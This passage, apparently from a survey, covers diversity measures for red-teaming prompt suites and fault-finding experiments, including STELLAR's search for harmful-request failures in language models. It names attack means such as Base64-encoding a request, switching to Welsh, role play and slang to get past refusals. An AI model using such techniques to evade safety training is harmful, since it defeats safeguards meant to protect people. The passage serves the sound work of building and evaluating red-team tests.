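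Red-teaming papers more often report Self-BLEU, which measures how many of each prompt's n-grams also occur in the other prompts. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses a single-word version as its main diversity score, for consistency with earlier red-teaming work.

Compression gives another way to find shared wording. Let C(p) be the size of prompt p after a program such as gzip has compressed it, and pq the two prompts joined together. The normalised compression distance is

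$$d_C(p,q) = \frac{C(pq)-\min(C(p),C(q))}{\max(C(p),C(q))}$$

If q repeats p, the compressor replaces q with a short reference back to p, so the distance is close to zero. This method finds repeated phrases of any length, so the developer does not have to choose n. A ten-word prompt contains little text to compress, so the measure is better suited to long prompts and conversations. Both measures capture only redundancy in wording.

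### Comparing meaning

Embedding distance depends on an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a vector e. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, scale it to run from 0 to 1:

$$d_E(p,q) = \frac{1-\cos(e_p,e_q)}{2}, \qquad \cos(e_p,e_q) = \frac{e_p\cdot e_q}{\|e_p\|\,\|e_q\|}$$

Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0, and perpendicular vectors have a distance of 0.5. A small distance means that the encoder has learned to give the two texts similar vectors, usually because they share a topic.

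Mutual entailment is a stricter test of shared meaning. A natural language inference model estimates the probability P(p→q) that text p implies text q, and Shelar and Desell average both directions:

$$d_{\neg E}(p,q) = 1-\tfrac12\big[P(p\to q)+P(q\to p)\big]$$

Two prompts are redundant under an entailment measure only if each implies the other. "I am the chef and I want the soup recipe" implies "I want the soup recipe", but not the reverse, so with perfect estimates their distance would be 0.5. Many prompts are questions or instructions, which are neither true nor false, so it is unclear what it means for one to imply another. Shelar and Desell found that the choice between embedding distance and entailment strongly affected which prompts a search grouped together.

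### Comparing responses, outcomes and labels

A tester who has already run the items can compare what happened. Suppose a rater scores each response from 0 to 1 on K kinds of harm, and s(p) is the list of scores for prompt p. The distance between response profiles is then

$$d_R(p,q) = \frac{\|s(p)-s(q)\|}{\sqrt K}$$

The distance between two prompts' harm scores is zero when the prompts lead to the same harms to the same degree, even if their texts have nothing in common. Refusals all score close to zero, so any two prompts that the target model refuses also look like duplicates.

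With results from several models, the tester can correlate outcome vectors. If r_pm is 1 when model m fails item p and 0 when it passes, and r̄_p is the average over models, the correlation is

$$\rho(p,q) = \frac{\sum_m (r_{pm}-\bar r_p)(r_{qm}-\bar r_q)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (r_{pm}-\bar r_p)^2\,\sum_m (r_{qm}-\bar r_q)^2}}$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this ranking redundancy in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*. It matches the definition of redundancy as predictability, the kind that matters for estimating a failure rate.

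This measure is less suitable for collecting failures. In the restaurant table, the same two models fail items 3 and 5, so the correlation ρ between those items is 1. The other two models fail item 4, so its correlation with item 3 is −1. Wang, Wang and colleagues use absolute values to compute the average redundancy of a suite, which would count items 3 and 4 as perfectly redundant. A tester could predict the results of one from the other, but would be asking for different secrets and finding failures in different models. With four models, only 16 different outcome vectors are possible, so any suite of 17 items contains at least two with identical outcomes.

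Finally, a judge, usually another language model, can label each item. Two items are then redundant if their labels match:

$$d_L(p,q) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mathrm{label}(p)=\mathrm{label}(q)\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of labels, each combining one of 14 risk categories with an attack style such as role play or slang. Of these measures, labels correspond most closely to types of failure, but they can't distinguish failures within a category. For example, a question about a guest's order and one about a waiter's home address would both count as privacy.

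### Measuring the variety of a set

A developer also needs to know how varied a whole suite is. Four measures are common, and the last two use a similarity matrix K, here with K_ij = 1 − d_ij.

- The mean pairwise distance is the average of d_ij over all pairs.
- The cluster count is the number of groups left after merging items that lie closer than a threshold.
- The determinant of K is 1 if no item resembles another and 0 if any two are identical.
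- The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, uses the eigenvalues λ_i of K/n, where n is the number of items:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score measures the effective number of items in a set. It equals n if all n items are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical. The table compares two sets of ten items.

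| Set | Mean distance | Clusters | Determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of five exact copies, 1 apart | 0.56 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Ten items, all 0.5 apart | 0.50 | 10 or 1 | 0.011 | 5.3 |

In the first set, 25 of the 45 pairs are 1 apart and the rest are 0 apart, so the mean distance is 25/45 = 0.56. K/n has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so the Vendi score is e^(ln 2) = 2. In the second set, the eigenvalues are 0.55 once and 0.05 nine times, so the Vendi score is 5.3. The first set is therefore more varied by mean distance, although it contains only two different tests, while the second is more varied by Vendi score. The second set has ten clusters if the distance threshold is just below 0.5 and one if it is just above.

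Mean distance also increases little when new material is added to a suite that is already varied. If a large suite consists of m equal groups of identical items, and items in different groups are 1 apart, its mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 groups to 20 raises the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

Friedman and Dieng show that the Vendi score also depends on how features combine. Suppose each restaurant item asks for either the recipe or a guest's order, and does so by either claiming authority or using fiction. The distance between two items is 0.5 for each feature on which they differ. One suite contains all four combinations. Another contains two items that ask for the recipe by claiming authority and two that ask for an order using fiction. Both suites have a mean distance of 0.67, but the first has a Vendi score of 2.8 and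 the second 2.0. The determinant is zero for both, even though the first suite contains no duplicates.

The Vendi score can undercount rare items. A suite with 96 copies of one prompt and four unrelated prompts scores only 1.25, although it contains five different tests. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with different orders, where lower orders give rare items more weight. The same suite scores 4.0 at order 0.1 and 1.04 at infinite order, which is the most sensitive to duplicates. A low order is better for counting failure types.

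The result also depends on how the developer scales similarity. Ten prompts with perpendicular embeddings have a Vendi score of 10 if similarity is the cosine itself, but 5.3 if it is 1 − d_E, because their distance is then 0.5. Both the Vendi score and the determinant assume that K has no negative eigenvalues. Cosines guarantee this, but a judge's yes-or-no verdicts can violate it. For example, if the judge calls A and B equivalent, and B and C equivalent, but not A and C, one eigenvalue is negative. The Vendi score is then undefined, because its formula takes the logarithm of each eigenvalue.

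### Form and content in human-written text

A measure of a set's diversity cannot correct a bad measure of distance between its items. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether common measures can distinguish answers that differ in content from answers that are only reworded. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to the same text, as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one response and rephrased it five times, which produced a second set that varied only in form.

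The test used 100 sets of each kind for each of three tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the kind of set. The correlation cannot exceed about 0.87 for a measure that never gives two sets the same score, because there are only two kinds of set.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
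| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings of the set | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

With the best possible cut-off for each measure, n-grams sorted 67% to 77% of the sets correctly, embeddings 79% to 90% and human ratings 81% to 95%. Guessing would get 50%. Tevet and Berant chose each cut-off using the same sets they tested it on, so a cut-off fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

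This is good evidence that n-gram measures miss the redundancy that paraphrases create, because the workers produced that redundancy on purpose. It is also fairly good evidence for embeddings, but only on sets of five short, everyday responses. Attack prompts are often longer and may disguise the request.

Two texts can also differ in content without the difference being useful. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) calls two responses functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other, as with two stories that have the same plot but different character names. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model responses by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier predicted the human labels better than BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, three standard measures of text similarity.

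The paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. With only 100 test pairs, sampling error alone makes the 79% figure uncertain by about eight points either way. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples for a similar classifier of mathematics solutions.

Errors of this size add up when a program counts clusters. Zhang and colleagues compare each new response with a random member of every existing class and place it in the first class that matches. Suppose the classifier wrongly matches 10% of pairs that differ, and its errors are independent. A response that belongs in a new class then has a 65% chance of being placed in an existing one if there are ten classes, and an 88% chance if there are twenty. The count would level off as a suite grows, even if testers kept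 finding new failure types.

### Effects of text length

A long description can dominate the Jaccard distance between prompts. Suppose two prompts begin with the same description of a birthday dinner, containing 120 distinct words, and then one asks what is in the soup and the other asks what table six ordered. If each question adds four new words, the distance is only 0.06, even though the prompts ask for different secrets. The distance between the soup question with the description and the same question without it would be about 0.96. Many encoders also cut off long inputs, so a question at the end may not affect the embedding.

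In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) found that text length affects diversity scores in real collections, and concluded that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ. They computed nine scores for human-written news text and for summaries by six language models, using 500 articles from each of two news collections. One score was the compression ratio, which is the size of all the texts joined together divided by their size after compression. A higher ratio means more repetition. Full articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, averaging 452 words, had a ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, had a ratio of 2.37. The same journalists' writing therefore looks less varied when the excerpts are longer.

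A search program that adds a long story to every prompt could change the diversity score of its prompts without changing what they test. Shaib and colleagues cut all the texts to equal length for one comparison, but doing this to a prompt could remove the actual request. If the program records the base request separately from the story or other disguise, comparing only the base requests would avoid the problem.

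They also found that compression ratio correlated strongly with most n-gram scores, so reporting several of these adds little. Self-BLEU and a count of long phrases that recur across texts added more independent information. Average BERTScore similarity, which uses embeddings, ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70 across nine sources of text. The analysis did not include human judgements of diversity, and a low correlation between two scores shows that they measure different things, but not that either measures something useful.

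### Cosine similarity and thresholds

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that cosines can be arbitrary for some linear recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the two item vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. One common training objective has the same value for both scalings, so the data cannot determine which cosine is right.

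Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Cosines from different permitted scalings made the same clusters look very different, although the comparison was only visual. Another training objective gives unique cosines. Training the model directly on cosine similarity is another remedy, and developers of sentence encoders commonly do this, so the proof does not show that embedding distances between prompts are arbitrary. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep models but did not test any.

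A better documented problem for prompt filters is that the same cosine indicates different degrees of similarity in different encoders. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated very dissimilar, most encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1.

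One of Cao's examples pairs "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human raters gave them a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gives a cosine of 0.82, and multilingual-e5 gives 0.95. A filter that removes one of any pair with a cosine above 0.9 would keep both sentences with the first encoder and only one with the second. It is therefore unsafe to reuse a threshold from another paper unless that paper used the same encoder on similar text.

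Even within one encoder, the same cosine may reflect different degrees of similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines from the encoder BERT understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements. They studied single words, so it is unclear how far the effect applies to whole prompts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check for whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder.

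### Negation

Suites that also measure whether a model refuses harmless requests include pairs of similarly worded prompts with different meanings on purpose. For example, "List the soup's ingredients, including the secret ones" and "List the soup's ingredients, not including the secret ones" differ by one word, but only the first is a request for the secret ingredients. A similarity filter could remove one prompt from each pair.

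To measure how encoders treat negation, Cao used a program to negate the first sentence of each rated pair, then checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair. For pairs that people rated very dissimilar, the negation was closer 99% of the time, which is reasonable because a sentence and its negation at least share a topic. But the negation was also closer for 52% of roughly equivalent pairs, and the other sentence was closer for only 77% of the most similar pairs. In the polar bear example, eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close.

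*The Sound of Absence* (2026) found the same pattern in two models that embed text and audio together. A negated description was at least as close to its positive version as to a paraphrase of itself.

Embeddings often contain information about negation, but it has little effect on cosine similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the difference between the vectors for "X" and "not X" in models that embed text and images. This difference vector was about 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts.

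This supports a fix that Cao proposes. The method uses triples of a text, a paraphrase and a negation to learn which coordinates best distinguish the paraphrase from the negation, and gives those coordinates more weight. Cao reports significant improvements, but uses the original weights for tasks where topic matters more. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the encoder on examples written by a language model. A developer could use either method for safety prompts, but would still have to check that it handles the many ways a request's meaning can change without the word "not".

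### Topic, intent and encoding

Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that n-gram and embedding measures can miss differences in risk category and attack style, so they use labels. For example, "How does the kitchen keep its soup recipe secret?" and "What is in the kitchen's secret soup recipe?" share a topic and most of their important words, but the first asks about security and the second asks for the secret itself.

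*RedTopic* (2025) compared diversity measures on red-team prompts, using embeddings from a safety guard, a language model trained to classify harmful requests and responses, to measure topic diversity. Variety in words and sentences showed little correlation with attack success, but among existing methods, those with higher success rates had lower topic diversity. Word and sentence scores may therefore fail to show that an attacker is concentrating on a few topics. That would fit the earlier report of attackers converging on one category of harm. Safety-guard embeddings can also miss differences between topics, because training doesn't require the guard to separate topics that its developers put in the same category.

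Conversely, a similarity measure can treat two items as different when they make the same request in different styles or encodings. In Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, "soup recipe" becomes "c291cCByZWNpcGU=". The two versions share no words, and an encoder trained on ordinary sentences is unlikely to place them close together. They are redundant for covering harms but are different tests for covering means of attack, because a model that refuses the plain request may answer the encoded one. As with bit strings, the developer has to decide whether to compare the encoded or decoded versions.

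### Dependence on the target model

A model whose safety training was entirely in English might refuse the soup question in English but answer it in Welsh, while a model with safety training in both languages might refuse both versions. The Welsh version would then add information only for the first model. No measure that uses only the text can reflect this difference, because the two texts are the same whichever model is tested. Shelar and Desell likewise caution that a large entailment distance does not establish that two prompts produce different behaviour.

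Response profiles and outcome vectors depend on the models tested, so they take a lot of compute to collect and can become outdated. A suite pruned using last year's models may lack items that would distinguish between this year's. Response profiles and outcome vectors are also affected by noise in the responses. If a model answers a prompt half the time, two runs of that prompt will disagree half the time, and their results can look like those of two different prompts.

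### How a search can exploit a measure

Validation studies usually test a similarity measure on text that was not written to score as diverse. But a search that rewards diversity keeps any text that raises the diversity score, including odd text that tests nothing new.

Suppose a search has found one successful prompt of ten distinct words, and makes ten versions by adding five different random words to each. Any two versions share ten of their twenty distinct words, so their Jaccard distance is 0.5. This gives the same similarity matrix as the ten equally spaced items in the earlier table, so adding random words has raised the Vendi score from one effective test to 5.3. The minimum severity suggested earlier for excluding random strings does not help here, because all ten versions may still succeed. Random letters can inflate compression-based measures of diversity just as easily, because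 they hardly compress.

Tevet and Berant showed that n-gram scores depend strongly on randomness. In a second experiment, they had a language model write responses at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Temperature had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.91 with n-gram diversity and 0.69 to 0.81 with human ratings of diversity. They conclude that temperature mostly changes form. At a high temperature, one of the varied story endings was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

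Other measures can be gamed in different ways. Unusual spellings or rare languages may move a prompt to a remote part of an embedding space. A prompt that briefly mentions a pirate may be labeled "role play", even if the pirate is irrelevant to the attack. An item that models fail at random has an outcome vector that doesn't correlate with any other item's, so it seems entirely new. Selection keeps such items whenever they appear, even by chance.

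### Combining measures

Papers commonly combine several diversity measures so that exploiting a weakness in one has less effect on the overall score. *MTSA* (2025) averages Self-BLEU diversity and embedding diversity with equal weights. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) takes a weighted sum of embedding diversity, lexical diversity and a judge's assessment of how varied the attack strategies are.

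Averaging the wording and label distances only reduces the problem. In the random-word example, a judge would give all ten versions the same label. Averaging a wording distance of 0.5 with a label distance of 0 gives 0.25, which lowers the Vendi score from 5.3 to 2.8, still nearly three times the correct score of 1. Taking the smaller of the two distances gives 0 for every pair and therefore the correct score.

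The smaller distance works well for rewarding a search, because a prompt then has to look new on every measure. It is risky for deleting items from an existing suite, because a close match in wording alone would be enough to remove restaurant item 1 or 2. Wang, Wang and colleagues accept this risk when they shrink general benchmarks, discarding an item if either its text or its outcomes are too similar to those of an earlier item. For a safety suite, it seems better to delete an item only when it closely matches another item on every measure, since keeping a spare copy usually does less harm than losing a failure type.

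### Calibrating a threshold on labelled pairs

A developer can also choose the threshold by having people label pairs of items from the suite itself as copies or different tests. Based on the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, the developer could ask labellers whether someone who had seen the result for one item would still learn something from running the other. For a safety suite, labellers would need to know whether the suite is meant to cover harms, means of attack or both.

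People who judge similarity need a specific question. Even when Tevet and Berant asked workers to rate only how much the form of responses varied, the ratings correlated with differences in content, at 0.35 to 0.56. They also found that people rate low-quality sets as less diverse, so labellers may wrongly treat two clumsily written prompts as duplicates.

The choice of pairs to label also matters, because copies are rare. The earlier 500-item suite, with 100 prompts in five paraphrases each, contains 124,750 pairs, of which only 1,000 are copies. A classifier that is right 79% of the time for both copies and non-copies would find 790 copies but also flag about 26,000 pairs of different items, so only 3% of the flagged pairs would be copies. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce the wrong flags to about 124. Estimating a rate that low requires thousands of labelled pairs of different items,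 or a sample concentrated on pairs near the threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

Calibration also becomes outdated as a search runs. If the labelled pairs come from the starting prompts, they contain none of the odd text the search later finds. Labelling a new sample partway through would show whether the threshold still works.

### Scoring the final set with another measure

Scoring a search's results with a second measure may reveal that the search exploited the first. Shelar and Desell formed groups using either entailment or the MiniLM encoder, then measured the variety of the best prompts with a different encoder, MPNet. In the random-word example, a score based on judge labels would show that a Vendi score of 5.3 for wording corresponds to only one distinct test.

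The check is useful only to the extent that the two measures differ. MiniLM and MPNet come from the same family of sentence encoders and were trained on largely the same data, so they may share mistakes. Cao found the same weakness with negation across encoders from several developers. A different kind of measure, such as outcomes on models that the search never queried, is less likely to fail in the same way. The second measure must also stay out of the search, because developers who repeatedly adjust the search until the second score improves are selecting for that score too.

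A person can also check for copies by reading a random sample of items, each beside its nearest neighbours under several measures. If none of 60 sampled items has a copy among its neighbours, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the suite's items do. The reader could still miss a copy that is not a near neighbour under any of the measures, such as an encoded version of a plain request, unless the program decodes the prompts before measuring similarity.

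## Fault-finding experiments in software, image classifiers and language-model applications

A varied suite is worth having if it finds more distinct faults than a repetitive one with the same amount of testing. Software testers call a defect in a program a fault, and each wrong result it causes a failure. In ordinary software, researchers can compare suites directly by planting known faults in a program and counting how many each suite exposes. This count does not depend on anyone's judgement of which tests are similar. Image classifiers and language models have no comparable list of defects, so researchers usually group failures by similarity and treat each group as one fault.

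### Selecting tests from an existing suite

Large programs accumulate thousands of tests, and running all of them after every change can take too long. *Ockhamareto* (2026) recounts that Shin Yoo and Mark Harman used Pareto optimality to select tests from an existing suite. Their 2007 work compared whole subsets of the suite by how much code each subset runs and how long it takes. A version with a third objective also counted the past faults each subset would have caught. On five programs, they showed that the usual greedy method, which keeps adding the test with the most new coverage per unit of running time, does not always return a Pareto-optimal subset.

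Annibale Panichella and three colleagues argued in 2015 that such searches work less well when their populations become too uniform. Their algorithm, DIV-GA, starts with subsets that differ systematically from one another. During the search, it adds subsets that point away from the direction the population has been moving. They reported that, in experiments on eleven programs, its subsets found more faults for the same running time than those chosen by greedy and ordinary multiobjective algorithms.

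DIV-GA keeps the subsets different from one another, but the tests within a subset can still be similar. A population of the subsets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} is as varied as three pairs can be, even if tests 1 and 2 are near-copies. Code coverage discourages copies within a subset, because a test that runs the same lines as another adds time but no coverage. It wouldn't do this in a prompt search, because a language model runs much the same code for every prompt.

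Pareto selection also helps more on some problems than on others. *TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations of input perturbations that damage a model's performance while changing the input as little as possible. Its experiments measure how quickly each method finds the full Pareto front, which was known in advance. A search scores 1 if it finds the front immediately and about 0.5 if it tries combinations in random order. On a problem with a broad front, Pareto selection scored 0.704, greedy search on a single combined objective scored 0.557, and random search scored 0.510.

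Hyun and colleagues found less benefit when they selected text changes that make language models alter their answers. MOEA/D, which divides a multiobjective problem into many single-objective ones, performed best of their four algorithms, but an ordinary genetic algorithm with one combined score came second. The searches also kept returning the same few changes, particularly replacing characters with similar-looking ones and words with synonyms that fit the context. Neither of the two objectives, effectiveness and token cost, penalises repetition.

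### Test set diameter

Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015), in *Test Set Diameter*, measured variety among the tests themselves. Cohen and Vitányi had already extended the compression distance from pairs to whole sets, and Feldt and colleagues applied that version to sets of tests. If L(S) is the compressed size of all the tests in set S joined together, their selection method uses

$$D(S) = \frac{L(S) - a}{b}$$

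Here a is the smallest compressed size of any single test, and b is the largest compressed size the set can have with one test removed.

The method starts with a large pool of tests and removes them one at a time. At each step, it removes the test whose removal leaves the remaining tests with the largest compressed size, and it stops when the set has as many tests as the tester wants. It needs only the test inputs, so a tester can use it before the program exists.

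The experiments used three Java libraries, JEuclid, NanoXML and ROME, which have between 1,630 and 11,704 lines of code. For each library, Feldt and colleagues generated 250 random inputs and measured how many each selection method needed to reach 95% of the best available code coverage. They determined the best coverage with a greedy algorithm that used data on which code each input runs. The table gives averages over ten runs.

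| Library | Any length: diameter | Any length: random | 90–110 bytes: diameter | 90–110 bytes: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEuclid | 6.8 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 135.3 |
| NanoXML | 8.7 | 43.1 | 19.4 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 3.0 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 51.0 |

The large advantage when input length was unrestricted is misleading, because the method selected inputs almost exactly in order of length, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. It removes short inputs first because removing them reduces the compressed size least. Long inputs run more code, so a tester who picked the longest ones might have done nearly as well.

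Feldt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with inputs of similar length. Selection by diameter still needed 49% to 70% fewer inputs than random selection, which is good evidence that variety helps independently of length. The advantage shrank again when all the inputs were long enough to run most of the program, and random selection did about as well because almost any input was a good test.

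Code coverage is only a proxy for finding faults. To measure fault-finding directly, Feldt and colleagues used Replace, a 538-line C program with 32 faulty versions, each containing one planted fault. A test found a fault if the faulty version responded differently from the correct one. Selection by diameter needed 45% fewer tests than random selection to reach 95% of the achievable fault coverage. The greedy algorithm did much better than either, but it had to know in advance which faults each test exposes. This is the cleanest fault-finding result for diversity in this group of studies, because the planted faults do not depend on compression. However, it comes from a single small program, and Feldt and colleagues conclude only that more varied sets "may" find more faults.

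The method also takes time. Selecting from 1,000 inputs of a couple of hundred bytes took 40 to 60 minutes on a laptop, and the time grows with the square of the pool's size, so 10,000 inputs would take about three to four days. If the program being tested runs quickly, a tester could spend that time running more random tests instead.

### Grouping the errors of image classifiers

The compression measure did not transfer to images. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) built sets of 100 images and gradually increased the number of classes in each set from one to ten. The average compression score stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 and did not rise consistently with the number of classes. Each calculation also took about an hour. Geometric diversity, a determinant-based measure computed from image features,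 increased with every added class.

They then asked whether more diverse sets find more faults, which required a way to count faults in a neural network. Their procedure was:

1. Collect the images that the classifier gets wrong, from both the training and the test data.
2. Describe each image by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate image-recognition network, plus its true class and the class the classifier gave it.
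3. Reduce these numbers to fewer dimensions and group the images with a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions.
4. Discard images that belong to no group, and count each remaining group as one fault.

Grouping the errors gave between 85 and 187 faults for each of six classifier-dataset pairs. For example, one classifier of small photographs made 2,880 errors, which formed 187 groups.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether the groups correspond to causes by retraining a classifier on its original data plus 85% of one group, then measuring its accuracy on the remaining 15%. Across the ten largest groups, average accuracy on the held-out images rose from zero to 67% for one classifier and 69% for another. Accuracy on the other groups rose only to 28% and 30%.

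This is a better check than inspecting the groups by eye, because it tests what a developer would do with a fault. It doesn't fully establish that each group has one cause. Retraining on an image also helps with similar images, so it could repair two kinds of error together if they look alike. Some of the improvement on other groups may come from training the classifier again, and measuring how much would require a retraining run without any added errors. The ten largest groups may also be cleaner than the rest.

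To test how diversity relates to faults, the researchers drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. On three of the datasets, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults found ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. These correlations are weak, and squaring them suggests that diversity accounts for about 6% to 15% of the variation in rank. Geometric diversity still tracked faults better than neuron coverage, a measure of how much of the network a set of images activates, which had no consistent relationship with faults.

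In preliminary experiments, the diversity of a set had no significant correlation with the number of misclassified images in it, but the errors in more diverse sets belonged to more groups. Counting failures alone would therefore not have shown any benefit from diversity.

Because VGG-16 features determine both the diversity score and the groups, spread-out images might fall into more groups whatever the classifier's faults are. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by grouping all the test images, including those classified correctly, and counting how many of these groups each set covered. That count had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults in any of eight comparisons. This makes the simplest version of the concern less likely, although recomputing the diversity scores with a different network would be a more direct test.

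*DeepGD* (2023) turned the measure into a selection method. It uses NSGA-II to choose sets of images on two objectives, geometric diversity and the classifier's uncertainty about each image. The classifier is more likely to mislabel images it is uncertain about, but those images may all come from the boundary between the same two classes. The diversity objective keeps the search from filling a set with them. The evaluation compared DeepGD with nine other selection methods and again estimated faults by clustering. If the clustering uses the same image features as the diversity objective, the comparison favours DeepGD.

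### STELLAR and STELLAR-D

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, brought this kind of search to applications built on language models. STELLAR does not edit prompts directly. It describes each test by a list of features of three kinds:

- Content, such as the category of harm, or the cuisine and rating of a restaurant.
- Style, such as politeness, slang or an appeal to authority.
- Perturbation, such as typing errors, missing words or filler words.

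The search mixes and mutates these lists, and a language model turns each list into a prompt. For instance, "bar, Italian, rating 4, polite" becomes a courteous request for a well-rated Italian bar. Another model judges the response. The program discards any prompt whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with another prompt's.

STELLAR rewards only failure, and its developers noticed that it concentrated on the regions where failures were most common. Their extension, STELLAR-D, followed in September in Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues' *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). It adds an archive of failures, and one round of the search works as follows:

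1. Create new tests from the current 20 and run them.
2. Score each response for quality, and measure the embedding distance from the prompt to the nearest failure in the archive.
3. Replace the worst tests with new ones.
4. Let NSGA-II choose the next 20, with low response quality and high distance as separate objectives.
5. Add a failure to the archive if it lies more than 0.2 from everything already there.

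The two versions differ in the third step, repopulation. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each place and greedily takes the one furthest from the archive.

At the end, both versions return every failure they found, including those too similar to enter the archive. A developer who wants a non-redundant suite would start from the archive instead.

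### Failures found and failure types covered

The experiments covered three kinds of application: language models, tested on whether they answer harmful requests; assistants that recommend places to drivers; and assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. Both kinds of car assistant included an open-source system and an industrial one from BMW. With different underlying models, there were 18 configurations. Each method had six two-hour runs per configuration. Sorokin and colleagues report over one million tests in total, but the design implies roughly half a million (576 runs of about 900 tests each). The reported total may include preliminary runs.

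To count failure types, the researchers pooled the failures from all the methods and embedded each prompt together with its response. They clustered the embeddings and treated each cluster as a type. They then sampled as many failures from each method as the least successful one had found, and calculated the share of clusters each sample covered.

Each cell of the table of safety results gives the average number of failures per run, followed by the share of failure types covered. Random search draws the features at random and does not use earlier results.

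| Target model | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 / 35% | 45 / 44% | 49 / 38% | 21 / 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 155 / 25% | 44 / 33% | 39 / 42% | 21 / 54% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 99 / 56% | 77 / 65% | 59 / 61% | 51 / 69% |
| GPT-4o | 216 / 58% | 96 / 74% | 114 / 69% | 77 / 76% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 269 / 63% | 199 / 73% | 209 / 67% | 96 / 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 412 / 63% | 230 / 73% | 251 / 70% | 198 / 70% |
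| Average | 207 / 50% | 115 / 60% | 120 / 58% | 77 / 65% |

Rewarding distance from the archive reduced the number of failures found by 44% with random repopulation and 42% with greedy repopulation, but equal-sized samples covered 10 and 8 percentage points more of the failure types, respectively. Sorokin and colleagues describe the difference in failure counts on the safety tests as not statistically relevant. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for GPT-4o, where STELLAR found 216 ± 17 failures and STELLAR-D 96 ± 9.

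Part of the loss probably occurs because distance is a full objective with no minimum severity, so refused prompts can take some of the 20 places. Repopulation also uses part of each round for tests that don't build on the search's earlier results.

Random search, which uses no archive or distance measure, covered more failure types than either diversified version on four of the six models, and more on average. On safety, STELLAR-D is therefore a compromise between finding many failures and finding varied ones. A tester who cared only about variety per failure would have done better with random search.

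The other applications gave mixed results. The figures below are averages over three underlying models.

| Application | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open source | 136 / 75% | 89 / 84% | 91 / 86% | 50 / 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 / 94% | 143 / 98% | 147 / 99% | 125 / 94% |
| Car control, open source | 90 / 47% | 56 / 47% | 50 / 50% | 25 / 54% |

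In navigation, the diversified searches beat random search on both measures. On the open-source car system, random search again covered the most types. On BMW's car system, every method covered 95% or 96%, so the comparison provides little evidence of which is better.

A method that systematically covers combinations of four features found 57 failures on the open-source car system, more than either diversified search, but covered only 28% of the failure types. Tests with varied features can therefore still fail in similar ways.

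### Equal samples and complete results

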